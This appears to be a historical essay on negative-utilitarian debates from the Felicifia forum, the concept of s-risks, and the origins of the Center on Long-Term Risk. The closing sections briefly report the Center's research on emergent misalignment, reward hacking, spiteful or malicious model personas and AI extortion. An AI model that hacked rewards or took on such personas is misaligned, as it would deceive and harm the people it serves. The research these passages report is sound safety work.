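The fourth step needs the assumption that nothing else suffers more as a result. Wild animals would go on suffering without people, for instance, so the argument works better if it covers all sentient life. The argument is then valid, and a strict negative utilitarian has to accept the fourth step or change the theory.

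Smart knew that Popper had two other principles, "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", which a ruler who ended the world would presumably violate. He replied that these principles hold because intolerance and tyranny cause misery in the long run, and there would be no long run after the world ended. If Popper insisted that the principles were independent of NU, Smart thought that anyone who took NU seriously would let it override them. This last reply is weak, because somebody can take three basic principles seriously without letting one always override the others. Smart's argument therefore refutes NU as a complete moral theory, but not Popper's combination of principles.

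Forum members discussed a more extreme case, in which the world is full of bliss and the only suffering left is a pinprick. Strict NU still implies that it would be better for the world to end. Schneider tried to make this easier to accept by arguing that past and future moments are as real as the present, so the pain of a pinprick never stops existing and might count as infinitely bad. Hedonic Treader replied that the bliss never stops existing either.

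Tomasik's better answer was that "heaven isn't morally good". Its inhabitants would enjoy it enormously, but he saw no importance in creating it where there had been nothing. Even a pinprick could therefore settle the question, without being terrible, because there was no moral good to outweigh it. But this answer is about creating heaven, whereas the objection is about ending a heaven whose inhabitants want to stay. Nonhuman Emancipation's rule against ending lives would apply to them, but Tomasik could not rely on it because he thought death was bad only through its effects on experience.

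Chao considered a similar case, in which the only suffering that would ever exist is a paper cut, and called the objection fallacious because nobody would exist in the empty world to regret it. This fails because people who exist can compare their world with an empty one, just as they can judge it good that some miserable creature was never born. David Pearce replies in *The Pinprick Argument*, on the BLTC Research website, that the real world contains horrors far worse than pinpricks. That is true, but the case doesn't need to be realistic to test whether happiness has any value at all.

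In a December 2021 comment on *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, Tomasik framed the matter as a choice between two intuitions. He found it more obvious that one should not let a person be tortured to create a thousand blissful people than that pleasure can outweigh a pinprick, though he admitted that he tended to live as if it could. A threshold view or a high enough finite weight on suffering would let him keep both judgements, but each has the problems described earlier.

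### Denying the implication, accepting it in theory, or adding other values

Some defenders of NU deny that it favours ending the world, because suffering creatures might evolve again, or human descendants might help wild animals or reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe. These are serious reasons for an actual negative utilitarian to want humanity to survive, but they don't answer Smart, who can stipulate that none of this will happen.

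Chao denied the implication on different grounds, pointing out that ending the world would frustrate almost everyone's preference to live. But if the world continues, every later generation will have new frustrations, and over a long enough future their total could be larger. Chao's theory can avoid this result by averaging over the people who already exist, but it then has the problem that Schneider found.

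A utilitarian can also accept the implication in theory but deny that anyone should act on it, arguing that people do the most good by following firm rules and developing a character that makes them unwilling to kill. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, finds this reply unsatisfactory because, under the theory, the act would still be right if it had the best results. He's right about the theory, but the reply still matters for conduct, since a person who follows such rules would not do what Smart's ruler does.

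A theory can reject the implication outright only if something besides suffering counts. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) adds a need to rule oneself, which he treats as equal in importance to the need not to suffer. Humanity could then rationally choose to go extinct if everyone agreed, but nobody would have a duty to cause extinction or a right to impose it on people who want to live. When needs conflict, his theory defers the decision instead of minimising. He concedes that this takes him outside standard utilitarianism. Future children have not agreed to anything, which remains a difficulty. Häyry counts their suffering as a strong reason against having children, yet when he discusses extinction he lets the species as a whole accept suffering that will partly be theirs.

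Forum members on both sides appealed to autonomy, though either choice would override someone's wishes. Tomasik told Hedonic Treader that supporting a great expansion of computing power would force people like him into a trade of hell for happiness that they would refuse. Hedonic Treader answered that rejecting the expansion would forcibly take the option to live and have pleasure away from those who wanted it.

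Another reason not to end the world is that people with unusual values accomplish more if they cooperate with others and respect what they want, and almost everyone wants the world to continue. In Smart's case, however, nobody would be left to cooperate with. Knutsson describes an argument that might still apply: in a very large universe, one's choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do, so someone who overrides everyone else's wishes should expect more agents to do the same, including agents with values they dislike. The argument depends on a disputed kind of decision theory, and even if it works, it makes the wrongness of killing everyone depend on what happens far away.

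### Whether classical utilitarianism does any better

Smart thought that classical utilitarians could explain why the ruler's act was wicked, because it would destroy people's happiness. Knutsson replied that their theory has the same problem in another form. Under classical utilitarianism, it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total well-being was slightly greater, even if the present world were already a paradise. Dale Jamieson had mentioned such a replacement argument in 1984, but philosophers kept citing the argument against NU and mostly ignored this one.

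To see how the theories differ, suppose the world will contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering if it continues. The alternatives are to end the world or to replace everyone with new beings who would have twice as much of both.

| Outcome | Classical utilitarianism | NLU, w = 200 | Strict NU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world continues | +90 | −1,900 | −10 |
| The world ends | 0 | −0 | −0 |
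| New beings replace everyone | +180 | −3,800 | −20 |

Classical utilitarianism favours replacement and the two suffering-weighted theories favour an empty world, so none of the three favours leaving people alone. In all three, killing someone matters only for its effect on the total, so the parallel holds for the killing.

If nothing replaces the victims, classical utilitarianism recommends killing everyone less often than strict NU does. Strict NU favours ending the world whenever the classical view does so because suffering exceeds happiness, and also in many happier cases. But killing everyone and replacing them in a way that increases both happiness and suffering, as in the table, is right only on the classical view. Knutsson says there is no clear way to count which theory recommends killing everyone in more cases.

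He also argues that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create happiness, and compares it to shooting somebody who is about to hurt others or putting down an injured animal. I don't think these comparisons support NU much, because the inhabitants of a blissful world are neither dangerous like the attacker nor in need of relief like the animal.

The parallel also leaves part of Smart's objection unanswered. Even when no killing is involved, classical utilitarianism implies that a blissful world with one pinprick should have come into existence, while strict NU implies that it should not. Knutsson deliberately separates this question from the violence and answers it by denying that there is positive well-being. He reports that even at the high points of his life he has felt mainly relief, and nothing he would call above neutral. He acknowledges that other people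 classify their experiences differently and that he is unsure what more can be said. His paper therefore removes one reason for preferring classical utilitarianism to NU, but people who are confident that their happiness is more than relief still have another. Someone who thinks that killing everyone is wrong whatever replaces them has a reason to reject both theories.

### Whether a rise in existential risk is good or bad

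In April 2011, the same disagreement came up on the forum, this time about the real future. In *Are increases in existential risks good or bad?*, Hedonic Treader (2011) used "existential risk" to mean anything that makes life from Earth less likely to spread through the galaxy. One essay had estimated that this expansion could add about 10^41 years of life. Hedonic Treader complained that Nick Bostrom and others too easily assumed these lives would be worth living, when some of the future's inhabitants might be torture victims.

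Ryan Carey, who described himself as an ordinary utilitarian, was undecided about whether people are happy on balance and bring about happiness, but he wanted to reduce existential risk because he expected humans to become more ethical. DanielLC thought people were unlikely to build a society that made them unhappy if they had the power to do otherwise, and that they would not waste limited energy on keeping wild animals. This argument is reasonable for those who hold power, but it applies less to minds that other people create and control, which worried Tomasik. He mentioned learning algorithms that suffer, scientific simulations of conscious beings, and methods that try out many minds and keep only a few.

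Jesper Östman agreed with DanielLC that fairly happy colonisers were much more likely than tortured ones, partly because dedicated workers are more productive than suffering slaves. He also said that other planets might contain astronomical amounts of suffering, among creatures that could never leave. He argued that even a negative utilitarian should want humans to spread if they could reach these creatures and help them without causing comparable suffering. Hedonic Treader cited a paper suggesting that planets with Earth's level of biodiversity are very rare. Östman accepted this as a reason to lower his estimate by five orders of magnitude, but said it might still be high.

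NU alone does not settle whether human extinction would be better than survival. Tomasik remarked that, ignoring space and considering only the next two billion years on Earth, human survival might well reduce suffering because people destroy wild animals' habitats. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, he later estimated a probability of about 70% that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented.

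For anyone who also counts happiness, the answer depends on the weight w in the formula H − wS. Tomasik once estimated that the future's expected happiness is between 2 and 50 times its expected suffering, using ordinary people's exchange rates between the two. If this ratio is R, the expected total is (R − w) times the expected suffering, so it is negative whenever w is greater than R. At w = 1 the future is good throughout Tomasik's range. At w = 10 it is bad if R is 2 and good if R is 50, and at w = 200 it is bad throughout. Here w multiplies the ordinary exchange rate, which may already give severe pain some extra weight. At his own exchange rate, Tomasik considered the future almost certain to be negative in expectation.

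Carey and Tomasik could therefore have agreed on every prediction and still disagreed about whether the future was worth having. Even if the total were negative, extinction might not be an improvement, since humans might have prevented more suffering elsewhere than they caused. Brauner and Grosse-Holz later reached the conclusion stated in the title of their paper, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, although they thought that simply extrapolating from the present welfare of humans and animals left the answer unclear.

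In 2011, Tomasik chose to "punt" on existential risk and try to spread concern for suffering, so that humanity's descendants would cause less of it if they survived. This avoids the dispute over how much weight to give suffering relative to happiness, because reducing suffering without changing happiness improves the total at any positive weight.

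## From the forum to the Foundational Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk

Later in 2011 Robert Wiblin, another forum member, asked for examples of futures that would contain a great deal of suffering. Tomasik posted three on Felicifia that December. He had already expressed worry about two of them, simulations of conscious beings and learning algorithms that suffer, in the thread on existential risk. He now called such algorithms inside an advanced AI "suffering subroutines" and credited the idea to Carl Shulman. In the third, humans spread wild animals to other planets.

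He kept adding to the post. In December 2012 he wrote that reducing the risk of extinction might be bad, because it mainly raised the chance that forces nobody controls would take over the galaxy. In March 2013 he estimated a probability of about 75% that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented.

### How the forum post became an institute essay

"Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering", the essay with the 70% estimate, is a later version of this post. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which hosts it, Tomasik first wrote it in December 2011 and made major updates in December 2012, March 2013 and October 2013. The first three dates match the dated parts of the forum post. The essay repeats whole sentences from the post with small changes. For example, the post says that "profit and power take precedence over pity", while the essay says that they "may take precedence".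 In the essay, Tomasik also thanks Wiblin for the question that inspired it.

Tomasik also reused a second forum post, from March 2013, in the essay. In it he had warned that negative-leaning utilitarians must not become "a despised group". The essay repeats this passage, including the comparison with eugenics, but changes the group to "suffering reducers". It also changes the losing side from the first post's "negative and negative-leaning utilitarians" to "suffering-focused values". Tomasik had thus adapted an argument for people who shared his theory to address anyone who cared about suffering.

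Tomasik changed the advice more than the forecast. The first post ended with a warning that people needed to temper their enthusiasm for a technological future soon, or might never get the chance. He cut this warning from the essay, where he instead recommends letting other people pursue space colonisation in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering.

He also calculated when colonising space to keep aliens out would reduce suffering. He assumed that compassionate humans would cause half as much suffering by colonising space as aliens would, but that there was a 50% chance of a rogue AI or ruthless competitors taking over Earth's colonisation and doing as badly as the aliens. If alien colonisation causes one unit of suffering, Earth's causes an expected 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units. Colonising space would then reduce suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come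 were above 75%, a probability that Tomasik thought was hard to defend. If rogue AIs, whether built by humans or aliens, were ten times worse than assumed here, the threshold would rise to about 95%. All of these inputs are guesses, and Tomasik gave them as a main reason for remaining unsure whether colonisation would be bad.

### Changing values

Forum members developed two strategies for people who feared the future but did not expect to stop it. One, which Tomasik had already chosen in 2011, was to influence people's values rather than the odds of survival. He saw no other option for people who weighted suffering as heavily as he did.

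In March 2013 he illustrated this with numbers. Suppose some amount of money could either lower the probability of colonisation by 10^-6 percentage points or cut the suffering that colonisation would cause by 2 × 10^-6 percent. If colonisation is certain to be bad, improving it is the better choice whenever its probability is above 50%. Tomasik then allowed a 30% chance that colonisation would be good, so that preventing it would be worth only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 as much. That lowers the break-even probability to 20%. The conclusion depends on the money having twice as large an effect on the suffering as on the probability of colonisation, which he simply assumed.

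In *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, Arepo broadly agreed but thought "values" was too narrow. Arepo argued that anything that makes life better if humanity survives should count, including a kind habit that spreads from person to person, and wondered whether the inventor of holding doors open had done more good than anyone else in history. Tomasik doubted that indirect methods could do more per dollar than direct advocacy if the goal was to make people want utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much well-being as possible. He was telling people who cared a lot about pleasure what they ought to promote, not promoting utilitronium himself.

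A more serious difficulty is that human values may not control the future at all. Tomasik had written that, if humans survive, they will most likely lose out to Darwinian competition. The agents that competed best would then control the future, so persuading people today to care about subroutines would achieve little. He answered that a "singleton", a single power able to stop such competition, might have a better than 25% chance of arising if humanity survived. That is enough to make the strategy worth trying, but it could still fail in most futures. He also doubted that human control would be an improvement, since humans are more likely than an alien or a rogue AI to simulate human-like minds.

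### Bargaining with the colonisers

Tomasik wrote in the second forum post that if he had a button to prevent humanity's descendants from colonising the galaxy, and had to decide at once, he would press it. But in the same post he argued for friendship with the people working to make colonisation possible. One reason was that their work might do less harm than it seemed to, because most of the catastrophes they were trying to prevent would leave survivors, and a civilisation rebuilt after a nuclear war might be crueller than this one.

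Tomasik tried to compare the two effects of preventing nuclear war. He assumed a probability of 0.004 that it would permanently halt technology and, with 40 survivable wars for each such halt, a probability of 0.16 that it would do damage without halting it. If colonisation has an expected value of −0.4, preventing the permanent halt does an expected harm of 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016. If colonisation has a probability of 0.2 and a future without the war is 5% less barbaric, preventing the survivable wars has an expected benefit of 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0016. The effects cancel, and Tomasik admitted that he had rigged the numbers so that they would. But he mistakenly treated colonisation as certain when calculating the harm of preventing a halt, while giving it a probability of 0.2 when calculating the benefit. If the probability is 0.2 in both calculations, the harm falls to 0.00032 and preventing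 nuclear war reduces suffering on balance.

On 19 March, after more reading, Tomasik added a note that the argument now convinced him less and that he was more worried about efforts to prevent extinction. He kept the policy of cooperation anyway. In the essay he credits Shulman with encouraging it and says that he resisted at first. He argues that opponents of colonisation have only a tiny chance of stopping it, but a much better chance of getting part of what they want through compromise. Each side also repeatedly decides which projects to fund and which policies to support. Tomasik compared this to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose over and over whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies never exploited the other player first.

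Suffering reducers have little to offer in this bargain. If they can't stop colonisation, its supporters lose almost nothing by refusing to compromise. Cooperation does well in Axelrod's tournaments because each player can punish the other in the next round, but nobody will be able to punish a civilisation that breaks its promise after spreading through the galaxy. The tournaments are a better comparison for present-day donations. Tomasik suggested that the two sides could cancel funding for opposing projects and spend the money on something they both support. He also saw a risk in the two sides being friends, because perhaps three of every four people newly drawn into effective altruism would end up on the more optimistic side.

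### The institute and its successor

On 11 July 2013 Tomasik started a Facebook poll to name an organisation that would study future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. He left his job at Microsoft that October. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* dates the founding of the Foundational Research Institute to July 2013 and adds that volunteers did all the work that year. The institute spent $28,422 in 2014. Tomasik writes that he "helped to start" it, so he had co-founders.

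Swiss effective altruists provided much of the organisation around Tomasik. GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, which later became the Effective Altruism Foundation, carried out the institute's activities in 2015. GBS Switzerland's *Brian Tomasik* described him as the institute's director and, in a post from February 2015, as "our researcher".

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our Mission* (2016) describes the institute's aims three years after its founding. The institute researched how best to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future, looked for "effective, robust and cooperative strategies" against dystopian outcomes, and advised individuals and policymakers. Cooperation, which Shulman had persuaded Tomasik to support, was by then official policy.

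The institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk on 6 March 2020, after moving to London. In its announcement, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the old name confusing and grandiose for such a small group. It left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism on present-day causes. The Center became an independent British charity at the end of 2021.

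### Naming s-risks and arguing for their neglect

In December 2012 Tomasik still described his goal as reducing existential risk. Bostrom's definition of the term covers anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and Tomasik argued that a galaxy full of suffering would do so. The institute gave such outcomes their own category. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor defined s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to the suffering one expects in the future and can affect. In their example, an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones is an s-risk but hardly an existential risk, since almost all of the future's potential remains.

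Althaus and Gloor write that Tomasik "essentially coined the term" in his essay. He supplied the idea and most of the long form but did not use the abbreviation there.

Althaus and Gloor gave several reasons why people neglect s-risks. Thinking about vast suffering every day is unpleasant, whereas preventing extinction appeals to people's wish to save themselves and their families. People also judge each scenario separately and dismiss it as unlikely, but if there were ten independent scenarios with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be about 40%. Althaus and Gloor conceded in a note that this reasoning applies equally to scenarios in which happiness arises by accident. They answered that humans value only a narrow range of things, so a process indifferent to human values is more likely to produce something terrible than something wonderful.

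Some prominent effective altruists had privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor thought this far too confident, though they agreed that happiness would probably exceed suffering if one counts extreme forms of each equally. They also argued that it is easier to avoid terrible outcomes than to reach a utopia, which is a small target. This makes s-risks look tractable in principle, but the essay includes no example of an intervention that had already reduced one.

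### A week of torture for forty years of happiness

To explain why suffering might deserve so much weight, the institute publicly asked people to consider accepting one week of torture in exchange for 40 years of happiness. Forty years is about 2,087 weeks, so anyone who refuses must consider torture more than 2,000 times as bad as happiness is good, for the same length of time. In 2012, Tomasik wrote on the forum that he would need thousands of years of happy life to accept one minute of burning at the stake. Even two thousand years is about a billion minutes, so his ratio was roughly 500,000 times as high as the one in the institute's trade. People with much less extreme views than Tomasik's could therefore also refuse that trade.

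A critic on the EA Forum would have accepted the trade, and guessed that the most torture he would accept for the same 40 years was somewhere between months and years. He argued that most people's choices and statements imply rates nowhere near 1 to 2,000, since they sit in the rain to hear a concert and they say they are glad to be alive. He also cited Michelle Knight, who survived eleven years of captivity and torture by her kidnapper and later wrote that she felt blessed. He took this to mean that the happiness in her life outweighed the suffering, which would imply a rate of about 1 to 3.

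Willingness to put up with rain shows only that people trade mild discomfort for pleasure, which Tomasik accepted too. Knight's testimony is more relevant, but the blessing she describes is that she survived and can help other people. She can be thankful for that without thinking that the rest of her life makes up for eleven years of torture, or that she would go through it again for more happiness. The critic does show that people who weight suffering very heavily are unusual and can't appeal to what most people would choose. This leaves open whether exchange rates can be mistaken at all.

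### Why Gloor favoured AI alignment

In a later essay on the EA Forum, Gloor asked what people should do if they mainly want to avoid bad outcomes. He called views with this priority "downside-focused" and included negative utilitarianism, threshold views and views that give suffering a high enough finite weight. Asked how high, he suggested very roughly 100 units of extreme happiness for each unit of extreme suffering.

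Gloor argued that preventing nuclear war or a pandemic would reduce s-risks by making civilisation more stable, but increase them by making colonisation somewhat more likely. He thought such a catastrophe was at least 80% likely to delay colonisation rather than prevent it, so eliminating these dangers would make colonisation 10 to 20% more likely. (That increase would be correct only if a catastrophe were otherwise certain, but a lower chance of catastrophe shrinks both effects equally.) He tentatively concluded that the added stability did not make up for the higher chance of colonisation.

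AI differs from other extinction risks because a superintelligent system that killed everyone would probably colonise space itself. Preventing this changes who colonises space rather than whether anyone does. An AI indifferent to suffering would create suffering minds if doing so helped its goals even slightly, whereas one with compassionate goals would accept some inefficiency to avoid it. This gives people who want to prevent suffering a reason to support AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their designers intend. The same reason does not apply to preventing extinction in general.

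However, an AI that is almost aligned could be worse than one with arbitrary goals. Someone trying to create as many happy minds as possible might make a small error and fill the galaxy with minds that suffer. An enemy could also threaten to torture people to extort concessions from an AI that cares about them, but this threat would not work on an indifferent AI. Gloor judged ordinary alignment work neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views, and strongly positive if researchers took care to avoid these failures. In 2013, Tomasik had been unsure whether a "friendly" AI would be better or worse than one that turned everything into paperclips.

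One commenter objected that Gloor's category grouped incompatible views. A strict negative utilitarian might want to end the world, while someone who gives suffering a little extra weight agrees with classical utilitarians about almost everything. Gloor answered that he was grouping views by the long-term projects they recommend, and that people on both sides should not sabotage each other. His grouping works for choosing projects, but only because cooperation rules out ending the world, the option on which the views disagree most.

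### The Center's work in 2025 and 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk now works mostly on AI. Its *2025 Plans* devoted most of its research effort to experiments with language models, partly to build relationships with AI companies. One subject is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in general. The Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists its part in the original paper on this effect, and a study which found that training on examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) can also cause it. The Center considers malicious personas especially worrying for s-risks. Its researchers also tested whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful.

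The other main subject is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way AIs bargain that leave no party worse off. For example, an AI might adopt an extra goal that matters little to anyone, so that an extortionist threatens that goal instead of people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the Center held a workshop on how AI companies could encourage such bargaining, published a research agenda, and tested whether models make commitments that would rule it out. The Center also narrowed its work on personas to malevolent ones.

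The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* still lists reducing involuntary suffering as its primary ethical focus, and says that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". The word "easily" is compatible with both a high finite weight and a lexical threshold, so staff do not have to choose between them, a question on which Tomasik was torn in 2013.

### How much came from Felicifia

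The clearest evidence of the forum's influence is an essay that Tomasik drafted there and the institute later published. Althaus and Gloor cited it as the origin of their central concept. Tomasik also used the forum to work out the cooperation policy that the institute adopted.

But Tomasik didn't get his concern for suffering from Felicifia. Timelines dates his website to June 2006, three months before Baum's first post. *Brian Tomasik*, a copy of his Wikipedia article, names Pearce, Peter Singer, Bernard Rollin and Yew-Kwang Ng as the writers who led him to consider wild animals, and mentions that he corresponded with Pearce. Both versions of his essay borrow Pearce's phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for expeditions to relieve suffering on other planets, and both rely on Bostrom for the idea that competition could replace human values.

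Althaus and Gloor say they are particularly indebted to Shulman and Bostrom. On Felicifia, Shulman replied at length to Tomasik's scenarios, but he also wrote on LessWrong, where Tomasik read his estimates of extinction risk, so the debt to him is only partly a debt to the forum. LessWrong users also discussed how Pearce's and Tomasik's views differed, and one asked whether classical, preference and negative utilitarians could agree on a common policy for the cosmos.

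Other similarities are weaker evidence. In 2017 the institute published a page on tranquilism, the view that an experience can't be improved if it contains no craving for change. This resembles Geinster's claim on Felicifia that the absence of hurt is bliss, but Buddhists have taught something close to it for over two thousand years. Caspar Oesterheld's 2017 paper for the institute on cooperation across the multiverse resembles Tomasik's suggestion, in the first forum post, that a decision not to colonise space would be evidence that similar aliens won't either. Tomasik had taken that reasoning from an article by Paul Almond, and Oesterheld could have found it in the literature on decision theory.

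The Center on Long-Term Risk's present research is even further from the Felicifia threads. Tomasik wanted people with different values to make a deal about space, while the Center studies how AI systems might bargain without making threats. The Center still lists him on its team page, but its work on language models depends on experiments that nobody could have run when the forum was active.
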